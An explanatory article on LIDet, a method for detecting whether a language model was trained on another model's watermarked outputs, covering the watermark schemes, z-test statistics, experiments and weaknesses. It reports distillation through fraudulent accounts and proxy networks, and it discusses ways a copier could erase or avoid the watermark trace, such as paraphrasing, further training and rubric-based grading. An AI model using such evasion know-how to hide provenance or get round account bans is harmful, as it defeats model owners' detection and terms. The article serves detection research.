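# LIDet: detecting whether a language model was trained on another model's watermarked outputs

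## How can one model's watermark end up in another model?

LIDet, short for "LLM Infringement Detection", is a statistical method for detecting whether a developer trained a language model on text from someone else's watermarked model. *Can Watermarks Be Used to Detect Large Language Model Intellectual Property Infringement* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers do not notice but anyone with the secret key can test for. Companies add watermarks so that they can recognise their models' text later. LIDet relies on the fact that a second model trained on this text can pick up a much weaker version of the pattern.

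Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Typically, a developer wants a model that is good at programming, but writing thousands of worked examples by hand is expensive. The developer instead sends programming questions to a strong model, the source model, through its API (the interface that customers' software uses to reach it) and keeps the answers. The developer then fine-tunes an existing base model on these answers, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised set of examples, and offers the result as a service. To the source model's owner, that service is now a suspect model.

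Distillation is common and often harmless, since companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), but accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and similar signs, which are evidence of who sent the questions. A watermark trace would be in the finished model, so the source model's owner could look for it there even without having caught anyone sending questions.

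Zhao and colleagues call the practice "IP infringement" and the developer who does it the "stealer", but US law does not clearly support these terms. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the owner has a weak copyright claim because an AI system cannot be an author. The Congressional Research Service likewise reports that US courts have so far recognised no copyright in works without a human author. Patents also fit poorly, and a trade-secret claim is difficult because any account holder can obtain ordinary outputs. An owner could therefore prove that a rival trained on its outputs and still have no infringement claim. However, distillation often breaches the provider's terms of service, and using false identities to get round a ban may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

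### The green-list watermark and its test

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. A standard function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a small intervention at this point, which later papers call KGW:

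1. Feed the previous n tokens and a secret number, the hash key, into a hash function. The output looks random, but the same key and the same tokens always produce the same output.
2. Use that output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list receives a fixed share of the vocabulary, the preset green ratio γ0, which is 0.25 in the LIDet experiments.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
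4. Convert the logits into probabilities and sample the next token as usual.

The number n is the window length. With n = 1, each possible preceding token has its own green list.

The bonus δ has more effect when several next words are plausible. Suppose two words are equally likely and only one is green. With δ = 2, the green word's probability rises from 50 to about 88 per cent. But after "Barack", the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9 per cent, and this stays above 99 per cent even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark is therefore stronger in passages with many plausible continuations than in passages with few.

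Testing for the watermark requires the key and the text, but no access to the model. The tester goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the n tokens before it, and checks whether the token that follows is green. Let T be the number of all tokens and G the number of green ones. If the writer knew nothing of the lists, and if each token lands on green with probability γ0, then G should be close to γ0T. The z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

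z = (G − γ0T) / √(γ0(1 − γ0)T)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues print a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, 28 of them green. With γ0 = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens by chance is 9. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 36), or about 2.6, so z is 19 / 2.6, or about 7.3 (the paper gives 7.4). A common rule declares a text watermarked when z exceeds 4. By the formula, unwatermarked text exceeds that threshold about three times in 100,000.

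A suspect model will rarely show so strong a signal, but a weak one can be detected with more text, because the z-score in the formula grows with the number of tokens. If 26 per cent of the tokens are green instead of 25, the z-score is only 0.14 over 36 tokens, too low to reveal the surplus. Over 20,000 tokens, the amount that Zhao and colleagues draw from each suspect model, it is 3.3. This works only if 25 per cent really is the share to expect from a model that was not trained on watermarked text.

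Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) simplified the scheme in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. (Xuandong Zhao is a different researcher from LIDet's Zhengyue Zhao.) Their version, Unigram, is the case n = 0. The hash uses only the key, so the same green list applies at every position, and the z-test stays the same. They proved that this doubles the watermark's robustness to editing, because replacing a word no longer scrambles the green list for the next word. They acknowledge that it also makes the watermark less secret, since someone who collects enough of the output can begin to guess the list from the words that appear too often. But this helps the watermark pass to another model, because training can also pick up a pattern that shows in plain word counts.

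### How training passes the pattern on

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token in the training text more probable, given the tokens before it. Watermarked answers contain more green tokens than they otherwise would. For example, the source model may pick "large" over "big" unusually often after "very" because "large" is green there. The training procedure doesn't distinguish this pattern from useful ones, such as the source model's good programming practices, so the fine-tuned model reproduces both to some degree. This happens even if its developer doesn't have the watermark key or know that a watermark exists.

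In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a model to reproduce another model's watermark. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each, then fine-tuned an unwatermarked copy of the same model on them with the ordinary training objective. For the stronger watermark settings, a typical 200-token text from the new model contained a signal that would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 unwatermarked texts, even though no watermarking code was running. This kind of training doesn't require the two models to share a vocabulary, which matters because someone copying a model may start from any base model. Weaker watermarks and those with longer windows took more data to learn.

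Learnability is how readily a model picks up a watermark's bias from watermarked text. A conclusive result with 640,000 passages is little evidence of how much of that bias remains after a modest fine-tuning run. The suspect models in the LIDet experiments trained on answers to only 5,000 queries.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call watermarked text radioactive because training on it leaves a statistically detectable trace in the trained model. Unlike Gu and colleagues, who wanted the student to acquire the watermark, they study contamination that the student's developer did not intend. Their experiments are the closest precedent for LIDet.

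### What the detector can and cannot see

Zhao and colleagues define a threat model, a description of what each side knows and can do. The detector owns the source model and has its weights, the watermark settings and the hash key. It can access the suspect model only through an API that returns text but no logits, and the stealer reveals neither the base model nor the training data. The detector can send questions, join the answers into one long text and run the z-test on it.

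The owner also can't use its own logs to identify the stealer's questions, because the stealer may use anonymous accounts and changing IP addresses. This assumption seems realistic, since Anthropic's report describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Two further assumptions make detection easier. The first is that the suspect model receives no more training after it is fine-tuned on the source model's answers. Gu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on ordinary text can remove a learned watermark, so a stealer who keeps training the model might erase the evidence unintentionally.

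The second assumption is that the stealer does not paraphrase the answers before training on them. Zhao and colleagues defend it by arguing that a paraphrased answer is the work of the paraphrasing model, so the stealer would no longer be copying the source. This defence seems weak because a rewritten solution to a programming problem can keep everything that made the original worth copying, even though rewriting changes the exact words on which the watermark depends. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test paraphrasing, further training, or mixing the watermarked answers with other data.

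Some distillation also falls outside the threat model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers against a rubric, to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained on the grades rather than on Claude's prose has little or no watermarked text from which to pick up a bias.

### A watermark that is already there

Earlier methods for protecting language models planted special words or signals in the output, and an owner had to adopt them specifically for protection. KGW and Unigram are watermarks meant for telling machine-written text from human writing. If a company already uses such a watermark, every answer from its API carries the mark, including answers that someone collects to train a copy of the model. Testing a suspect model with LIDet then takes queries and computing time but no change to the source model.

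At least one large provider now watermarks its models' text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026) announced that future Claude models would carry a text watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. By November, the company's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for current models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, worldwide and including the API. Neither page mentions distillation as a reason, and the defences Anthropic listed in February did not include a watermark.

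Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a scheme from Google DeepMind. SynthID-Text chooses among likely tokens by a kind of tournament, whose outcome depends on the key and the preceding tokens. The two schemes that Zhao and colleagues tested instead raise the logits of a green list. Anthropic describes its watermark as changing only the source of the randomness. When "overcast" and "grey" would both work, the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other, without consistently favoring either. This description fits a distortion-free watermark, which leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys.

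Unlike with Unigram, a model trained on such text has no overall list of favoured words to learn, but there may still be something it can learn. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, an outside audit of Claude, Desyatirikov (2026) points out that under fixed keys a given run of preceding tokens always favours the same candidates. Whether a student model would learn this pattern must depend heavily on how long the run is and how often the keys change, and Anthropic has disclosed neither. LIDet's published accuracy comes from tests on Unigram and on KGW with n = 1, so it can't be assumed to apply to Claude.

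How much watermark a text carries also depends on what kind of text it is. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of its watermark than other writing, because so much of code has to be exact, and coding was among the abilities that both Moonshot and MiniMax sought.

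## Why does the ordinary watermark test fail on a suspect model?

When Zhao and colleagues ran the ordinary z-test on suspect models, they found two problems. If the questions differ from those in the stealer's training data, much of the learned watermark doesn't appear in the answers. And for many hash keys, the share of green tokens in unwatermarked text isn't 25 per cent, so the test measures the surplus from the wrong baseline.

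### Asking the wrong questions

To measure how much the watermark test weakens when the owner doesn't know the stealer's questions, Zhao and colleagues put 5,000 programming questions to Llama-2-7b-chat, their source model, and fine-tuned Bloom-7b, an open model from a different family, on the answers. They did this with KGW at n = 1, with Unigram, and with no watermark as a control. They then asked each fine-tuned model three sets of questions: the training questions, other programming questions from the same collection, and general questions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The table gives the z-scores over 20,000 tokens.

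| Questions put to the suspect model | KGW, watermarked training data | KGW, clean control | Unigram, watermarked training data | Unigram, clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training questions | 5.61 | 0.41 | 27.6 | 0.73 |
| Other programming questions | 5.12 | −0.28 | 24.6 | 0.53 |
| General questions | 1.21 | −1.79 | 11.2 | −3.67 |

The test weakens much more when the owner asks about the wrong subject than when the owner only lacks the exact questions. With KGW, the share of green tokens drops from 26.6 per cent on other programming questions to 25.4 per cent on general ones. That gives a z-score of 1.21, which, by the formula, unwatermarked text would reach about one time in nine. Unigram's score also falls by more than half, but at 11.2 it is still far above any usual threshold. These scores come from single models, so they are more useful for illustrating the problem than for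 measuring its size.

The ordinary test probably fails because a model learns the watermark's bias separately for each context. If a model is fine-tuned on programming answers, its training data contains many examples of the bias after tokens that are common in such answers, but few after tokens that are common in recipes or travel advice. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, for every watermark they tried, the more often a run of tokens occurred in the training data, the more likely the trained model was to follow it with a token that the watermark favours. In unfamiliar contexts, the model presumably writes much as it did before fine-tuning.

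Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Watermark Basins*. They fine-tuned 100 models on a source model's watermarked solutions to mathematics problems, then applied a token-counting test with a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of clean models. With a window of one token, the test flagged 49 per cent of the fine-tuned models when they answered further problems from the same collection, 19 per cent when they answered programming questions and 4 per cent in general chat. It flagged only 13 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so testing a model on the subject it was trained on may not be enough. The watermark and the counting rule differ from those in the LIDet experiments, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

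Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found learned watermarks fairly robust to a change of domain. But their student model trained on 128 times as many texts, all general web text, and their main test used news-like text. Web pages and news articles share far more contexts than programming answers and everyday advice do.

Even among general questions, some are much worse than others for detecting a watermark. Zhao and colleagues drew four sets of questions from Alpaca and plotted z as the text grew. If the share of green tokens stayed constant above 25 per cent, z would rise with the square root of the length. For two of the sets, the KGW score became high enough for detection. For another, it sometimes dropped sharply as the text grew, and the questions responsible usually had short or repetitive answers.

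Under this formula, extra text can lower the score. Suppose 26.5 per cent of the first 10,000 tokens are green. That is 150 more green tokens than expected, and z is 3.5. Another 10,000 tokens at the same rate would raise z to 4.9. But if the next 10,000 are 25 per cent green, which is the expected rate, the surplus stays at 150 while the standard deviation grows, and z falls to 2.4. If they are 24 per cent green, z falls to 0.8.

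Short answers tend to be unhelpful for the test because they leave the model little choice of words. A model asked for 7 + 6 restates the sum and gives 13, which can't reveal a learned preference for one synonym over another. Repetition is also a problem because, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out in their original paper, a repeated run of tokens gets the same colours every time. If a stock opening phrase contains one red token, 200 answers with that opening add 200 red tokens but only one independent piece of evidence.

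### Why the window has to be short

Even if the owner guesses the right subject, the test's success depends on the watermark's window length, n. Zhao and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with longer windows, again testing on other programming questions. The z-score was 24.6 for Unigram (n = 0), 5.12 for n = 1, 2.11 for n = 2, 1.15 for n = 3 and 0.20 for n = 4. The clean controls all scored between −0.3 and 0.6, so a window of four tokens left no visible trace. This is a problem because, as they note, text watermarks typically use windows of about that length to make the green lists harder to reverse-engineer.

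The test fails because a long window spreads the training data thinly. Suppose the 5,000 answers average 300 tokens each, for a total of 1.5 million. Under Unigram, the student can learn the same set of favoured tokens from all of them. With n = 1, it must learn separate preferences for each preceding token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are fewer than 50 examples per preceding token on average, though common ones have thousands. With n = 2, there are about a billion possible pairs of preceding tokens, and nearly all of them never occur in the training data.

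Gu and colleagues had found the same decline in 2023, with far more data. They measured the watermark in 200-token texts by the p-value, the probability that unwatermarked text would contain so many green tokens by chance. For the typical text from their student model, the p-value was 2 in 10¹⁵ for n = 0, 8 in 10 million for n = 1 and 1 in 10 for n = 2. In the source model's own text, it was below 1 in 10¹⁵ for all three windows. A longer window therefore makes the watermark harder for the student to learn, but no weaker in the text that the stealer collects.

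More training can recover some of the watermark. Gu and colleagues also tried a variant in which the student learns from the source model's full probabilities, which a stealer with an ordinary API account usually can't get. Training this student five times longer on more data lowered the p-value for n = 2 from 0.1 to 0.012. A model trained on millions of stolen answers might therefore learn a watermark that a model trained on 5,000 doesn't.

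The token-counting test still misses most models trained on modest amounts of watermarked data. For each window length n, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,200 models of 24 kinds, training each model on 1,900 watermarked mathematical solutions. The test, set to allow one false alarm in 1,000, detected 29 per cent of the models with n = 1, 12 per cent with n = 2 and 1.3 per cent with n = 3.

### Why a short window makes the key matter

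The owner therefore needs a short window, but a short window makes the test's starting figure of 25 per cent unreliable. That figure, the preset green ratio, is the share of the vocabulary that is green, with "the" and "zebra" counted once each. The natural green ratio is the green share of running text, where "the" counts thousands of times. The two ratios match only if the common words happen to be split between green and red in the right proportion.

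With Unigram, if "the", the comma and the full stop each make up 4 per cent of a text and 25 per cent of the other tokens are green, those other tokens contribute 22 percentage points to the natural green ratio. The ratio is then 22 per cent if all three common tokens are red, 26 if one is green, 30 if two are and 34 if all three are. With a random key, the first two cases each have a probability of about 42 per cent. The ratio averages 25 per cent over all keys, but no single key produces that value.

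More text doesn't fix this, because a longer text has the same proportion of commas. A longer window does help. With n = 1, the comma is green after some words and red after others, so the chance effects of many lists partly average out, although frequent pairs such as "of the" still affect the result. With n = 4, the result depends on runs of five tokens, and few of these occur often enough to matter.

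Zhao and colleagues checked this on 100 unwatermarked answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, using 100 random keys for each window length. The natural green ratio varied most for the shortest windows and settled near 25 per cent as the window length n grew. The ratio also changed from key to key when they tested a clean model with the ten keys from their main experiments. Their chart's scale runs from 15 to 35 per cent for Unigram and from 20 to 30 per cent for KGW with n = 1.

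The inventors of Unigram knew of the difficulty. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of a model told to repeat "goal" a hundred thousand times like a football commentator: either every token is green or none is, and no useful limit on false alarms exists. For more varied text, they prove that, with probability 1 − α over the random choice of green list, an unwatermarked text of T tokens scores no more than

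√(64V ln(9/α) / (1 − γ0)) + 16C ln(9/α) / √(γ0(1 − γ0)T)

where C is the count of the commonest token and V is the sum of the squared counts of all tokens, divided by T. They suggest computing a threshold from this for each text. The guarantee is sound but far too cautious for a suspect model. If the commonest token makes up 4 per cent of 20,000 tokens and α is 1 per cent, the second term alone is about 1,400, while a text consisting entirely of green tokens would score only 245.

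The same problem occurs with human-written text. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran the z-test on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens under ten keys, with γ0 = 0.25. False alarms were much more frequent than the formula predicts, though the gap shrank as the window widened. One unwatermarked passage, from an entry on a genus of insects, had so many repeated tokens that its p-value was 10⁻²¹.

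They also found that it helps to count each combination of window and next token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended. A comma that follows the same word 300 times then counts once, so its colour can no longer shift the whole result. Combined with an exact test in place of the z-test's approximation, this brought false alarms into line with theory, except for a slight excess at n = 0. The test that Zhao and colleagues use as their baseline counts every token, and they don't compare LIDet with a version that skips repeats, so some of the instability they report may come from counting repeats. But skipping repeats also discards text, above all with Unigram, where each vocabulary item would count only once however often the model used it. It is an open question whether a faintly learned watermark would still be detectable in their setting after that loss.

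### What the mismatch does to the score

The z-score magnifies small errors in the starting point. If the natural green ratio is γ instead of γ0, a clean model's expected score is no longer zero but

(γ − γ0)√T / √(γ0(1 − γ0))

Over 20,000 tokens, each percentage point of mismatch moves z by about 3.3, the same amount as a real surplus would. A clean model whose text is naturally 27 per cent green scores about 6.5. Zhao and colleagues use thresholds of 4 for Unigram and 2 for KGW, so the ordinary test would wrongly flag this model under either. For KGW, a natural ratio above 25.6 per cent is enough to put a clean model's expected score above the threshold. Collecting more text makes a faint watermark easier to detect, but it also makes this error worse. At 80,000 tokens, the clean model with 27 per cent green text would score about 13.

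A key with a low natural ratio causes the opposite error, as the KGW scores on general questions suggest. The model trained on watermarked answers scored 1.21, below the threshold of 2, so it passes the ordinary test. But its clean control scored −1.79. The watermark had raised the score by 3, which the ordinary test doesn't detect because it measures from zero instead of from the control's score. This one pair is modest evidence, since chance alone varies each score by about 1 and the difference between them by about 1.4. The Unigram control's score of −3.67 is harder to explain by chance. If the natural ratio were 25 per cent, clean text would score that low only about once in 8,000 tries.

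No fixed threshold can avoid both false positives and missed detections. A threshold low enough to catch the KGW model at 1.21 would wrongly flag clean models under every key with a slightly high natural ratio, and one high enough to clear the model at 6.5 would miss most traces of KGW. The false positives are also systematic, since an owner who keeps using one key will make the same mistake about one clean model after another.

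Newer tests still have this problem to some degree. Chang and colleagues propose comparing the owner's key with 999 decoy keys instead of counting green tokens. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, their test wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of clean cases with the median key, but between 23 and 26 per cent with the worst of 1,000 keys, depending on the window. With 1,000 keys and only 129 clean cases, chance alone could have produced a worst rate of about 13.5 per cent.

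The clean controls also change how the experiment with different questions should be read. When Zhao and colleagues moved from programming to general questions, the KGW-trained model's score fell by 3.9. They attribute this to the change of subject weakening the watermark. But the clean control's score also fell, by 1.5, even though it had no watermark. Measured against the control, the watermark's contribution fell from 5.4 to 3.0. That is a drop of somewhat less than half, whereas the raw score fell by three quarters. For Unigram, the contribution fell from 24.1 to 14.9.

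The rest of the drop came from the natural green ratio, which depends on the kind of text as well as on the key. Programming answers and everyday advice have different common words, so the same green list can give a slightly higher ratio for one than for the other. An owner therefore has to estimate the ratio from clean answers to the same questions they put to the suspect model, rather than measure it once for a key and reuse it for any set of questions.

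## How does LIDet work, and how accurate is it?

LIDet gets these clean answers from anchor models, which are available language models that do not carry the watermark. The owner already has one, since it can run the source model with the watermark switched off. The anchors' answers show which questions are likely to reveal a watermark, and they also provide an estimate of the natural green ratio. Zhao and colleagues describe a procedure that comes down to six steps:

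1. Put a pool of candidate questions to every anchor model and keep the answers.
2. For each question, calculate how varied the tokens in the answers are (the token entropy, H) and how closely the anchors agree in their share of green tokens (the cross-model generalizability, η).
3. Rescale the two scores, add them, and rank the questions by the total.
4. Put the highest-ranked questions to the suspect model and join its answers into one text of T tokens.
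5. Calculate µG, the share of green tokens in the anchors' answers to the same questions.
6. Calculate the ordinary z-score of the suspect's text and flag the suspect if the score exceeds a threshold that depends on µG.

Only steps 4 and 6 involve the suspect, so the owner can reuse the questions and µG for later suspects. A new hash key changes which tokens are green, and therefore changes η and µG, but the owner can recount the green tokens in the saved answers instead of questioning the anchors again.

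### Choosing the questions

The token entropy of a single answer is

H = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ)

where P(τ) is the share of the answer's tokens that are the token τ. LIDet averages this over the anchors. An answer made up of N different tokens, all equally common, has an entropy of ln N, so e^H is roughly the number of different tokens that an answer effectively uses.

In one example, Llama-2-7b-chat answered a question about new healthcare technology with a long list ranging from telemedicine to gene editing. The answer's entropy was 5.43, equivalent to about 230 equally common tokens. Its answer to 7 + 6 had an entropy of 2.71, equivalent to about 15. Mistral-Instruct-7b, the suspect model, scored 5.43 and 2.69 on the same questions. This suggests an owner can use the anchors to predict which questions will draw varied answers from a suspect, though two questions are only an illustration.

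The other score, η, is the negative variance of the anchors' green ratios for a question. If one anchor's answer is 24 per cent green and another's is 27 per cent, each is 1.5 percentage points from the mean, so η is −0.000225. If their answers to another question are 20 and 32 per cent green, η is −0.0036. The first question is more useful, because a clean suspect's green ratio is also likely to be close to the anchors' ratios.

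A larger η, meaning one closer to zero, therefore indicates better agreement. One sentence in the paper recommends selecting queries with smaller η, but this seems to be a slip. The formula for a question's priority, v, ranks larger values higher:

v = (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) + (η − η_min) / (η_max − η_min)

The minimum and maximum are taken over all candidate questions, so each part lies between 0 and 1.

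The two scores probably overlap more than their definitions suggest. Chance alone gives the green ratio a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in an 18-token answer, compared with 2.5 points in a 300-token answer. Anchors will therefore tend to disagree more on questions with short answers, and η will rank those questions lower, as H does. Long answers also require fewer queries, since reaching 20,000 tokens takes about 70 answers of 300 tokens but more than 1,100 answers of 18 tokens.

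### Correcting the threshold

LIDet flags a suspect when z exceeds

z_th = (µG − γ0)√T / √(γ0(1 − γ0)) + α

Here α is the fixed threshold of the ordinary test, 4 for Unigram and 2 for KGW. The rest is the score to expect from a clean model whose natural green ratio is µG. Subtracting that part from both sides of z > z_th gives

(G − µG·T) / √(γ0(1 − γ0)T) > α

This is the ordinary test with µG instead of γ0 as the expected share of green tokens. The denominator still uses the preset ratio γ0, but when µG is 27 per cent, using µG there too would change the score by less than 3 per cent.

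The clean model whose text is naturally 27 per cent green scores about 6.5 over 20,000 tokens. If the anchors' answers are also 27 per cent green, z_th is about 8.5 for KGW, so LIDet does not flag the model. The correction can also lower the threshold. The KGW-trained model that scored only 1.21 on general questions had a clean control that scored −1.79. If the anchors' green ratio matched the control's, the threshold would fall to 0.21, and LIDet would flag the trained model but not the control.

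However, the anchors have to be very accurate. Over 20,000 tokens, an α of 2 corresponds to a surplus of only 0.6 percentage points, or about 120 green tokens. Suppose the anchors' answers are 26.4 per cent green and the clean suspect's natural ratio is 27 per cent. The threshold is then 6.6, and LIDet has an almost even chance of flagging the suspect. An equal error in the other direction can hide a real watermark. For Unigram, the margin is 1.2 points. At 80,000 tokens, both margins would be half as wide.

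Zhao and colleagues tested a clean suspect under ten keys for each watermark. Its green ratio was much closer to that of the anchor, Llama-2-7b-chat, than to the preset 25 per cent. But the formula treats µG as exact, although it is estimated from a limited amount of text. If two anchors supply 20,000 tokens each, chance variation in their answers raises the expected false-alarm rate at α = 2 from 2.3 to about 5 per cent.

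The anchors must also be free of the source model's watermark. If the owner picks an open model trained on watermarked answers, µG will be too high, and LIDet may fail to detect a suspect model that was also trained on them. This is harder to rule out for recent models the longer the watermark has been in use.

### The experiment with 320 models

To measure LIDet's accuracy, Zhao and colleagues trained 160 models on watermarked answers and 160 on unwatermarked ones. The answers came from two source models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-Instruct-8b, and the questions were about either programming or mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Bloom-7b and Mistral-Instruct-7b, with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For each combination of source model, subject and base model, they used two watermarks, Unigram and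 KGW with n = 1, with ten random keys each.

They then tested every model on general questions from Alpaca, as an owner might do without knowing what the stealer had asked about. The ordinary test used randomly chosen questions and the fixed threshold. The counts in this table come from multiplying the paper's error rates by the size of each group.

| | Unigram, ordinary test | Unigram, LIDet | KGW, ordinary test | KGW, LIDet |
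|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models wrongly flagged, out of 80 | 39 | 5 | 19 | 9 |
| Watermark-trained models missed, out of 80 | 22 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 61.9% | 96.3% | 63.1% | 88.1% |
| Detection success rate | 23.8% | 93.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Across both watermarks, LIDet classified 92.2 per cent of the models correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for the ordinary test. Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90 per cent in their abstract, which is true of the average and of Unigram but not of KGW. Accuracy differed little between base models, at 91.3 per cent for Bloom and 93.1 per cent for Mistral.

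The detection success rate (DSR) is stricter than accuracy because it pairs each watermark-trained model with a clean counterpart and counts a success only if the test classifies both correctly. Overall, LIDet's DSR was 87.5 per cent and the ordinary test's was 25 per cent, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each model. The ordinary test scores so low because the key's natural green ratio often puts both models in a pair on the same side of the threshold.

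LIDet is even more accurate when the questions match the subject of the training data. When models trained on programming were asked programming questions and the others were asked mathematics questions, LIDet missed none of the 160 watermark-trained models and flagged only 3 of the 160 clean ones. The DSR was 100 per cent for Unigram, and for KGW it was 97.5 per cent on programming and 95 per cent on mathematics. Switching from general to matching questions also reduced the ordinary test's misses from 62 to 8. It still flagged 46 clean models, down from 58, because matching questions bring out the watermark but don't correct the baseline.

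An owner who doesn't know the subject could run LIDet on several likely ones. But each extra test raises the chance of flagging a clean model, so the owner would need a higher α.

### What the threshold and the questions each contribute

Zhao and colleagues removed or changed one part of LIDet at a time and found that its accuracy depends mostly on the threshold.

| Version of LIDet | DSR, Unigram | DSR, KGW |
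|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Fixed threshold instead of z_th | 16.3% | 23.8% |
| Random questions | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Questions ranked by η only | 92.5% | 80.0% |
| Questions ranked by H only | 91.3% | 78.8% |
| Questions with the lowest η first | 80.0% | 61.3% |
| Questions with the lowest H first | 73.8% | 57.5% |

With the fixed threshold, carefully chosen questions give no better results than the random questions of the ordinary test. With the corrected threshold, choosing the questions adds 5 successful pairs out of 80 for Unigram and 7 for KGW. Ranking by either score alone achieves most of this modest gain, as expected if both scores mainly favour long answers. The poor results from the lowest-ranked questions suggest that avoiding bad questions matters more than finding the best ones, and confirm that a larger η is better.

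An owner with little time could therefore skip the ranking, test the suspect model and the anchors on random questions, and keep most of LIDet's accuracy. Without the anchors, LIDet would lose nearly all of its accuracy.

### How often LIDet accuses a clean model

LIDet flagged 14 of the 160 clean models, or 8.8 per cent. For KGW, it flagged 9 of 80, although an α of 2 should produce a false-alarm rate of about 2.3 per cent, or roughly 2 models. For Unigram, it flagged 5 of 80, although an α of 4 should produce almost no false alarms.

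Chance variation in µG could explain part of the excess for KGW but very little of it for Unigram. Another likely cause is repeated tokens, which the z-test wrongly treats as independent evidence. Fernandez and colleagues concluded that the test's p-values become reliable only with windows much longer than eight tokens, but LIDet uses windows of zero or one. Sander and colleagues proved that skipping repeats gives a valid test for this task, but LIDet doesn't skip them. The remaining cause is a real difference in natural green ratio between a clean suspect and the anchors. The published results don't show how much each cause contributes.

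Even with a false-alarm rate below 9 per cent, many of the models LIDet flags could be false alarms if few of those tested were trained on watermarked answers. In the experiment, half were. If an owner instead tested 100 rival models, 10 of them trained on its watermarked answers, LIDet's overall error rates imply that it would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 8 of the other 90. Only 54 per cent of the flagged models would have been trained on the owner's answers (64 per cent with the Unigram watermark and 46 per cent with KGW). If only 1 model in 100 had been, the figure would be about 10 per cent over both watermarks.

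A higher α would reduce the false alarms, but LIDet would miss more watermark-trained models, especially with KGW, whose traces are already faint. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy for only one value of α per watermark, so their results don't show how well LIDet could balance false alarms against missed models. They also don't describe using a separate group of models to choose these values. If they chose the values after looking at the 320 models, accuracy would be somewhat lower on new models.

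### Which clean models were tested

The 160 clean models were also unusually similar to the two anchors, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-Instruct-8b. The same two models served as sources, and every clean model had been fine-tuned on unwatermarked answers from one of them. LIDet therefore estimated each clean model's natural green ratio partly from the source it had learned to imitate.

This isolates the effect of the watermark well, because both models in a pair learned from the same source model's answers to the same kind of question. A test can't tell them apart just because one writes like Llama. An owner could also realistically use its own model as an anchor. But the experiment didn't include a suspect trained on answers written by people or by another company's model, as a rival accused in practice may have been. Such a suspect's natural green ratio could easily differ from the anchors'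 by more than the 0.6-point margin for KGW.

The clean group is also less varied than its size suggests. The researchers used only four sets of unwatermarked answers, one for each combination of source model and subject, and trained each base model 20 times on each set. This produced eight kinds of clean model. By comparison, Chang and colleagues checked their detector against 43 off-the-shelf models from 15 families.

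*WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which proposes a watermark built into a model's weights, shows how much a detector's false positive rate can depend on the choice of clean text. In one experiment, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of texts from the unwatermarked version of the model. The same threshold flagged 4.7 per cent of human writing, 4.1 per cent of texts from another model family and 4.5 per cent of texts from a harmless fine-tuned version of the original. These rates don't carry over to LIDet, because their detector is different and works on texts of 300 tokens, but LIDet's α has likewise been checked against only one sort of clean model.

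They solved this by calculating a threshold for each kind of clean text and using the highest. An owner using LIDet could similarly run it on many unrelated models and raise α until nearly all pass. The sampling settings need the same care, because the owner may not control how a suspect's API picks tokens. When its thresholds were based on randomly sampled text, the detector in *WoE Wrote It?* flagged up to 5.5 per cent of innocent text from models that always chose the most probable token.

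### Limits of the experiment

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the strength of the watermark or training settings such as the amount of data and the learning rate. They argue that this matters little because earlier work had already studied these factors. They expect that the success rate "will certainly increase" if a stealer trains all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, or collects more answers.

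Later evidence partly supports them. Chang and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which determines how many new weights the training can adjust. With a window of three tokens, their detector found 16 per cent of the watermark-trained models at rank 16 and all of them at rank 512. A token-counting test, which is closer to LIDet, also did best at the largest rank they tried. But a stronger trace only reduces the number of watermark-trained models that LIDet misses, not the number of clean models it wrongly flags, so "certainly" is too strong.

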